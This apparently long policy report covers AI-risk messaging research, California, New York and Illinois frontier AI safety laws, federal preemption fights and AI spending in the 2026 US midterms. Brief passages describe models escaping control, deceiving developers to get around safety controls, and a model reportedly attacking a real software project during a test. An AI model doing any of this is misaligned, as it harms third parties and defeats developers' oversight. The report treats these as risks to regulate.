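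Extinction motivated people least in both this trial and the American test, but the theme that motivated them most differed. Jobs came first in one study and in the middle of the other. The studies took place in different countries and used different lists of themes, with nothing on the environment in the American test. A campaign that chose its message from either study alone could easily choose badly.

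The British trial also measured behavior, and by the end more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is stronger evidence than most surveys provide, but signing a petition takes seconds, and the overall figure doesn't show which harm led people to sign or whether they would still care a month later. The biggest gap in this research is the lack of evidence on whether effects last, because an election may come a year or more after people see a message.

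*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggests that extinction messages may fail because they are vague rather than because they are frightening. In the study, the most compelling of several stories was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. That story was the only invented one, and the others came from news reports about real harms. A future danger can therefore be more compelling than a present one if readers can picture a person suffering from it.

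### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He talked for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

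They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

The people who came were not representative of the public, so the study can't show how a typical voter would react. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and 93% already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their average estimate of the danger was also about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

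The surveys also cannot show how much the talk changed attendees' minds, because there was no control group that heard a talk about something else. People who answer the same question again an hour later may give the answer they think the speaker wants, even in an anonymous survey. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who filled in the first survey could not be matched to a second one. If unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second survey, the average would have risen even if nobody changed their mind. The organizers could have avoided most of these problems by assigning seats by lottery and, a month later, surveying both the people who got seats and those who didn't.

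Of the 15 newcomers, who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. All the groups had started from similar estimates, so the newcomers did not simply have more room to rise. Perhaps the argument affects people most the first time they hear it. But newcomers may also be more inclined to agree with a confident speaker, and 15 people is a very small sample.

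### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think campaigners should not use the extinction message even if it works. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The paper replies that there is no reason not to care about both kinds of risk.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version of the critics' claim as having two steps: talk of extinction creates hype and investment, and the hype draws effort away from present harms. The argument requires both steps to be true. The paper gives a reason to doubt the first, which is that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and probably caused much of the worry about extinction too. Even if talk of extinction did create hype, that would not necessarily stop anyone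 from dealing with present harms.

In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about AI catastrophes displaces concern about AI's immediate harms. Participants who read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more. This is good evidence that, in individuals, one concern does not simply replace the other.

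Institutions may respond differently from individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can take on a new worry without dropping another, but a legislative committee that holds one hearing on AI has to choose a subject. Campaigns about jobs or children could therefore also crowd out catastrophic risk.

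### Will everyday worries lead to the right policies?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that governments can later use laws prompted by everyday harms to address catastrophic risks. If parents are angry about chatbots that have talked teenagers into suicide, for example, legislators could respond with mandatory safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. But they accept that legislators might stop at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without giving any regulator the ability to examine a dangerous model.

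The likely outcome depends on the worry. The table sets out the policies that each message most naturally suggests.

| Opening message | Natural policy | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Retraining, support for workers, limits on replacing staff | Small, unless the rules slow development as a whole |
| Children | Age checks, parental controls, safety tests for chatbots | Small, unless regulators also test for dangerous abilities |
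| Environment | Limits on data centers | Uncertain, since companies can build elsewhere |
| Weapons | Tests of whether models help people make weapons; tighter security | Direct for misuse, weaker for loss of control |
| Extinction | A pause, licensing or international limits | Potentially large, if a government adopts them |

The 1963 test ban calmed the public while the arms race continued, but the alarm over spray cans gave regulators a power broad enough to cover other threats to the ozone layer. For AI, the question is whether a law about teenagers' use of chatbots also lets regulators inspect models for other dangers.

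Supporters of the extinction message can reply that campaigners who use it are at least asking for the right thing. Averages may also understate its value, because a small group that cares strongly about an issue can matter more than a majority that cares mildly. A message that most people find unconvincing could still turn a few into committed activists, and Trippenbach and colleagues note that early warnings of extinction had this effect on many people who now work on AI safety. The message may also work better on politicians. ControlAI, a British campaign group that talks openly about extinction, has persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians to support action on the risk.

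Warnings about extinction have not attracted large crowds so far. The biggest march by PauseAI, the largest international protest group on the subject, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. Local campaigns against data centers bring out far more people, but they target a specific building with a scheduled decision, so the difference in turnout reflects the target as much as the message. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Observatory's earlier report, described majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction as still unlikely.

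Besides extinction and effects on everyday life, campaigners can warn about attacks with weapons that AI helped to design. Such an attack could kill a very large number of people, so it counts as a catastrophic risk, and it is a form of misuse, which most Americans fear more than rogue agents. In the 2025 message test, warnings about these weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A year later, Republicans and people over 60 were less worried about the speed of AI than Democrats and young people were.

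## State AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required AI companies to take precautions against a catastrophe. A year later he signed a milder one, and New York and Illinois then passed laws modeled on it. Most polls had found majority support for the bill he vetoed, so his two decisions are a good test of how much public opinion affected the result.

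### The bill that failed

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If a violation caused harm, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules.

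The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Its supporters included Elon Musk, a large labor union, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, opposed it, as did many startups and investors.

### Polls with opposite results

Both sides of the debate could cite a poll of California voters.

| Dates in 2024 | What the question said about SB 1047 | Support | Oppose |
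|---|---|---|---|
| July | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, with arguments for and against | 59% | 20% |
| August 9–12 | A new state agency, fines for startups, and companies leaving California | 28% | 46% |
| September 13–14 | Safety protocols, audits and a state board, with arguments for and against | 62% | 25% |

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) describes the August poll, which gave no argument in favor of the bill. The poll told people that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", though few small startups could have spent $100 million on training a model. An earlier question told the same people that AI might create up to 11 million jobs in California. The Chamber of Commerce promoted the result. The American Prospect quoted Wiener as saying that the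 question described "a made-up bill".

The July figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it also had an interest in the result. It wrote the September poll's questions with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of AI regulation. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the full wording. This wording is much fairer, though it puts the supporters' case last and leaves out jobs and costs.

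Support in the September poll was also soft. It led by 37 points on the first question, but when the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, the lead fell to 15 points, with 48% siding with the supporters and 33% with the critics. Most respondents probably had no settled view of SB 1047 and judged the description in front of them. A majority liked the idea when they heard both sides, but few are likely to have based their vote on it. Even the AI Policy Institute acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues.

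### Newsom's reasons

Governor Newsom's main objection in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company was using a model in a risky setting, and that it was not based on enough evidence. But he accepted that there was a problem to solve and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He did not mention voters or polls, and Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, complained about this the same day in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024).

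The law Newsom signed in 2025 has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047, and most of its duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It regulates small developers of specialized models no more than SB 1047 would have, so his objection about size does not explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. Either he had stopped worrying about small models, or other parts of SB 1047 had bothered him more.

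### What the three laws require

The California law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), also by Wiener. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's is Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). All three apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and define a frontier model by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They also define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. An incident that killed 51 people could meet this definition but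 would be far smaller than the global catastrophes that campaigners most fear.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects a model from theft (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The company must follow its framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

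The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy most of this, often word for word. The table shows the main differences.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amendments in March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
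| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it happened | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

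Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but these fines apply only to the large ones. For a company that barely qualifies as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.002

Only a state's attorney general can seek the fines.

### What changed between the veto and the signatures

Public opinion doesn't explain the change well, because national concern about AI was about the same in 2025 as in 2024. Californians had already backed SB 1047 by more than two to one in the September 2024 poll, two weeks before Newsom vetoed it. The contents also became less strict, contrary to what voters had told pollsters they wanted. When Anthropic proposed softening SB 1047, the AI Policy Institute found that only 23% of Californians wanted a less strict bill.

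SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, annual audits and new board. It required companies to disclose their precautions but no longer set a standard for how safe a model had to be.

An expert report gave Newsom a reason to accept this version. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, he announced that leading researchers would help the state write better rules. Their final report, in June 2025, emphasized transparency. In July, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that he was rewriting SB 53 around the report's recommendations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light", and the law cites it. This is better evidence of Newsom's reasons than his stated objection to SB 1047, because he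 had asked for a firmer scientific basis and the report supplied one. But Newsom chose the experts, so he could also have used their report to justify a compromise he already wanted.

Companies were also friendlier to SB 53. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes praise for the bill from Anthropic and Meta. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it, which partly explains the endorsements. They still mattered because they let Newsom sign the bill without appearing to drive away an industry he wanted to keep.

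All three governors also blamed the federal government. Newsom cited "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" when he signed SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Congress had not passed such a framework in 2024 either, and Newsom knew it, because he wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might be justified without federal action. Congress's inaction is therefore a better explanation for why states were making these decisions than for why Newsom changed his mind.

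New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, rewrote an AI safety bill instead of vetoing it. The version the legislature passed in 2025 banned the release of models that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She offered the legislature a text close to California's.

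City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the bargain that followed. The sponsors won the 72-hour deadline, more detailed safety plans and a new state office to enforce the law. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and a test based on computing costs that would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California.

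Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, credited the public, writing that parents across New York had pushed the RAISE Act "over the finish line". The sponsors' announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), described expert warnings and millions of dollars of opposing lobbying but did not mention parents or polls. Hochul did appeal to the public when she wrote on social media that the federal government did not care about protecting people from AI but that she did. She evidently thought the law would be popular but did not think she needed to keep its strictest parts to please voters.

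Illinois went further and met less opposition. The House passed SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, although TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits. An OpenAI representative told senators that the three states could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". Without matching state laws, large companies might by then have faced 50 different ones, so they had a commercial reason to endorse a law much like California's.

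The Illinois sponsors mostly talked about danger. Representative Daniel Didech cited a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and the use of AI to attack a water utility. The Senate sponsor spoke of acting before a preventable catastrophe (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Governor JB Pritzker said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" and that Illinois would not let companies push costs onto ordinary people. None of these officials said they were acting because of a poll, but politicians rarely admit to that, and private records of the negotiations are unavailable.

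The influence of a small network of advocates on these laws is easier to trace than that of voters. The California Legislature (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the sources of SB 53. The Secure AI Project's policy director later helped shape the Illinois bill. More than 20 technology and youth-safety groups also wrote to Newsom in favor of SB 53, arguing that children would be safer if social media had faced similar rules from the start. Public support probably made it safe for legislators to work with these groups, but it did not determine what the governors would sign.

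### The fight over preemption

Congress could have preempted these state laws, meaning that a federal rule would override or block them. On May 22, 2025, the House narrowly passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A week later, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported that voters of both parties strongly opposed the ban. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, published the poll as part of its campaign to have the ban removed.

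In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas turned the ban into a condition for receiving some federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with him on a five-year version that exempted laws protecting children and musicians. She then withdrew her support, saying the compromise would still let large technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

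Fewer senators opposed the ban than voted to remove it. Cruz and other senators who had been ready to pass the ban voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. The outcome had depended on a handful of Republicans and was settled the night before the vote.

Child-safety groups probably influenced that contest, since Blackburn gave children as a reason for backing out. Tennessee's music industry probably did too, because the state had recently passed a law against AI imitations of artists' voices. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also opposed the ban in May, and 17 Republican governors asked Senate leaders to drop it a few days before the vote. These officials were defending the states' power to make laws, and would have done so whatever the subject.

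The case that voters influenced the outcome is weaker. The ban was one provision in a large tax and spending bill, and probably few people followed it. Blackburn announced a campaign for governor of Tennessee the next month, so she had reason to consider how voters there would see her vote. Public opinion could plausibly have influenced her, though perhaps mainly through organized groups. Catastrophic risk was a minor theme throughout, and SB 53, which was not yet law, survived largely because of a coalition with other concerns.

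Republican leaders made another attempt at preemption in late 2025 but failed to add it to the annual defense bill. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. The order also called for a federal law that would override many state rules, with an exemption for those protecting children but none for those about catastrophic risk. The exemption for child protection suggests that the White House had learned from what happened in July which laws would be hardest to attack.

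In June 2026, Tech Oversight Project (2026) released polls from the districts of Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who were working on a bill to block state laws on the development of AI models. The group reported widespread opposition to the bill in both districts. Polling the sponsors' own districts was a sensible way to threaten them, but both polls came from an opponent of the bill. Congress had not passed a bill to override state AI laws by the November election. Obernolte and Trahan's draft, which would override such laws for three years, was still a proposal in December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

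### How the laws might lower the risk

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them lets a state block a model for being too dangerous, so they can reduce catastrophic risk only by changing what companies choose to do or by giving officials information that leads to stronger action later.

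Disclosure works if somebody reads the documents and can impose consequences on a company that breaks its commitments. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own published framework seemed to require. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. OpenAI had published such a framework before the law existed, so an outsider could have made the same complaint in 2025, but SB 53 added the possibility of a fine. However, OpenAI wrote the ambiguous requirement itself, and the law allows it to weaken that requirement if it publishes a reason.

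Incident reports could warn officials about a danger before it grows. In aviation, investigators learn a great deal from near misses, but the state AI laws leave many of them out. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls counts even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

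In July 2026, for example, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the British test. A company could reasonably conclude that California did not require a report, because nobody came to harm and the model deceived an outsider rather than its developer, Anthropic. The attack was among the most alarming incidents of the year, and a law meant to give early warning should probably cover it.

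Audits are meant to keep companies from being the only judges of their own compliance. From 2028, an Illinois auditor must have access to unredacted documents, may not have a financial interest in the company, and must describe any material failure to comply. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. Scott Wisor of Secure AI told Dougherty that an auditor will check whether a company followed its plan, but that a company could follow a bad plan perfectly and still release something risky. TechNet, by contrast, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. California took a step toward such standards in September 2026, when Newsom signed a law on independent assessments of AI systems. Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as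 voluntary.

Employees may notice problems that auditors miss. SB 53 protects those who report a serious danger, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger would have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law.

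The strongest criticism of the laws is that they mostly require what companies were already doing. The California and New York legislatures acknowledge in their laws' opening findings that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. This may be why the companies found the laws easy to support. The legislatures respond that not every developer's disclosures were consistent or sufficient. A legal duty also makes it harder for a company to quietly drop a promise when competition is intense and the promise would matter most. The required reports on internal use are a more substantial addition, because a company's most capable model may be unreleased. How much the laws improve safety depends on what companies would have done without them, and the laws have been in force too briefly to tell.

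There is little public evidence so far even on whether companies are complying. California exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from its public records law. The state's first annual summary, with the companies' names removed, covers the period up to January 1, 2027. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A low count in California's first summary would be hard to interpret, because there may have been few incidents, companies may have failed to report them, or the definition may have excluded them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect how other governments regulate AI. If so, a good reporting system in California could improve safety more than the fines do.

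Some California legislators already think SB 53 is not enough. On December 7, 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, they introduced several stricter bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, writes that one, Assembly Bill 1, brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Another would limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research and delay the use of new models in that research, and a third would impose an outright moratorium. These bills would go well beyond the one Newsom vetoed in 2024. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan could override state laws of this kind.

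## AI and data centers in the 2026 US midterm elections

State legislators wrote the first AI safety laws while few voters were following the subject. By the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, candidates across the country were advertising against data centers, the computer facilities where companies train and run AI models. Political groups for and against AI regulation had spent more than $70 million. Democrats won control of Congress by a wide margin, and critics of the AI industry claimed part of the credit.

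The elections are a good test of salience, the third step in the causal chain, because they show what people did as well as what they told pollsters. Opponents nearly always won local votes on data centers, but AI clearly decided few, if any, races for Congress.

### What voters said about AI

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says the question was about "AI data centers", and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses the same phrase for its own exit polls. The narrower wording is probably accurate, in which case the 56% includes people who were thinking only of their electricity bills.

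AI ranked far below the top issues when pollsters made voters choose between them. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that the economy and the state of democracy came first. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, telling a Newsweek panel that AI was "literally the bottom option".

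| Poll | What pollsters asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI data centers were a factor in the vote | 56% crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | The most important issue facing the country | About 40% the economy; about 30% the state of democracy |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers; cost of living came first |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote | 1% AI |

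The exit-poll question overstates how many votes AI changed, because people can call any number of issues major, including ones that didn't affect their vote. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. An issue can change a vote only if the voter sees a difference between the candidates on it and cares enough to switch sides or turn out. Some people who had already decided to vote Democratic may also have named data centers as a reason because they had just seen the advertisements.

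The low figures could also understate AI's influence. Reason points out that voters' main complaint about data centers is that they raise electricity prices, so some people who named the cost of living were partly thinking of AI. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) similarly argues that AI was connected to issues that did decide votes, including the economy and anger about corruption. That is fair, but voters also worried about gas and grocery prices, and nobody knows how much of their anger about prices had to do with AI. The share of voters whose choice depended on AI was probably much closer to 1% than to 56%. Even 1% could decide a very close race if those voters would otherwise have supported the other candidate.

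Voters were discontented with AI and data centers even though the issue had low salience. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A Hart Research poll found that battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The environmental group Climate Power, which released the poll, has an interest in the result. An advantage on an issue also wins few votes if voters care more about other issues.

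### The main groups and their results

Most of the AI money came from super PACs, and four networks mattered most.

| Group | Funders or leaders | Aim | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Light regulation, with one federal law overriding state laws | Lost its main competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
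| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for frontier developers, with support in both parties | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | Defeat candidates close to the AI industry | All six targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and unions of teachers and professors | Make money from the AI industry "politically toxic" | All five targets lost |

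Part of the AI industry supported stronger rules. Anthropic, a leading AI company, gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Groups that wanted stronger rules also spent more on candidates than groups that wanted lighter ones, $44.4 million to $27.9 million by Gage's figures, so worried voters did not have to overcome a better-funded opponent in that spending.

Published spending totals differ. Gage's two figures, from a tracker run by the news site Transformer, add up to $72.3 million as of November 6. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Stan's total is higher even though the article appeared on November 5, so White's tracker probably includes some groups or expenses that Transformer's leaves out.

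A much larger figure appears in White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, because that total includes the cryptocurrency industry. A later article, White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI:

$250 million − $170 million = $80 million

Leading the Future's well-known $100 million figure refers to the backing it announced in August 2025. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Gage found $3.2 million in federal records for the network's support of Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, compared with $4.8 million in press reports. The super PACs' post-election filings were due on December 3, so the totals may still change.

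### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight over AI took place in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together that was almost 30% of all the AI money in Stan's total:

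(8.1 + 15) ÷ 79 ≈ 0.29

Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had defeated the legislator it most wanted to stop, which may deter others from sponsoring a similar law. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally. Bores lost even though Public First outspent its opponents by almost two to one. In 2022, Carrick Flynn, another well-funded candidate who had made catastrophic risk a central issue, lost a Democratic primary in Oregon. Two defeats do not prove that campaigning on the issue loses primaries, but well-funded campaigns have not yet turned concern about catastrophic risk into a reliable group of voters.

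Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco with Public First's support. He had represented the city in the state senate for years, so voters had many other reasons to choose him.

### Did AI decide any races for Congress?

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centers helped Democrats win. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published in Transformer the day after the vote, disagrees, saying that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. This judgment is more credible because Transformer covers the politics of AI and so has reason to exaggerate how much AI mattered.

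The strongest-looking evidence against Hashim is the record of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, whose targets all lost. Supporters describe it as 11 wins out of 11, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people. Nine of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Suppose that national conditions alone gave each of the nine an 85% chance of losing. If the races were independent, all nine would lose about a quarter of the time:

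0.85⁹ ≈ 0.23

The chance would be higher in practice, because a national swing tends to defeat candidates together. Groups can also choose opponents who are already vulnerable, which inflates their record. In White's analysis of crypto spending, the largest crypto network backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The tenth target was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat who represented part of Los Angeles. His defeat is more interesting because the Democratic wave can't explain it, but many things besides AI could have decided a single race.

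The results for candidates backed by Public First are a rough test of whether money could outweigh party. Public First supported Democrats through one super PAC and Republicans through another, with the same aim of stronger rules for frontier developers. Gage lists four of its Democrats, all of whom won, and five of its Republicans, four of whom lost. The Republican who won, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, had much more help from another source. Public First spent $263,000 on his primary, while a crypto network spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election. If support for AI safety had been worth many votes, more of the Republicans should have won.

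Newsweek's staff had rated every member of Congress from skeptical to enthusiastic about AI, and its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were enthusiasts. That number means little without knowing how many of the surviving Republicans were also enthusiasts. Newsweek also found that party predicted members' views on data centers, with Republicans averaging 3.64 on a five-point scale and Democrats 1.97. Any swing against Republicans would therefore have removed mostly supporters of data centers, even if no voter had thought about data centers.

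A better test would compare the Republicans whom AI groups attacked with others who had won by similar margins in 2024 but faced no such spending. South Carolina would be an important case. The Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Graham, one of the largest recipients of AI industry money, after calling her "Data Center Darline". But the advertisements also presented Graham as a puppet of President Trump who cared too little about living costs, and Democrats won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas on the same night. AI may have hurt Graham, but a Republican could easily have lost in such a year without it.

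Campaign professionals disagreed about whether the subject won votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about technology companies or AI, spending an estimated $60 million, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The group argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for this message unless their testing had shown that it worked. But Reason reports that operatives in both parties thought the message was working poorly, and that Democrats who emphasized data centers tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats could not distinguish themselves on the issue. Democrats may also have used the message more in districts that were harder to win. Either way, the advertising data don't support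 the claim that AI produced the landslide.

Candidates responded to the public mood before the election. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Mills's panel that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Mamo had not seen their private polls and was inferring their motives. Still, a similar shift by governors from both parties is better evidence that officials responded to the public than the election results are. Shapiro won and Abbott lost, so becoming more skeptical did not guarantee reelection.

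### Win over both parties or punish the industry?

Critics of the AI industry are divided between two strategies. Public First tries to build support in both parties, so that a law on frontier AI can pass whichever party is in power. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance try to make politicians afraid to accept the industry's money or defend its interests, and they mostly attack Republicans. According to Gage, groups of the second kind think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself.

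The anti-industry strategy had the better record in 2026, but the wave makes that comparison almost meaningless. The strategy also fits public opinion more easily. Most of the advertisements that Tech Oversight studied linked technology companies to the cost of living or corruption, which voters already cared about. Relying on those concerns is a weakness when the goal is to reduce catastrophic risk, because a politician elected to stand up to billionaires can satisfy those voters by taxing data centers or ending subsidies, without requiring anyone to test a dangerous model.

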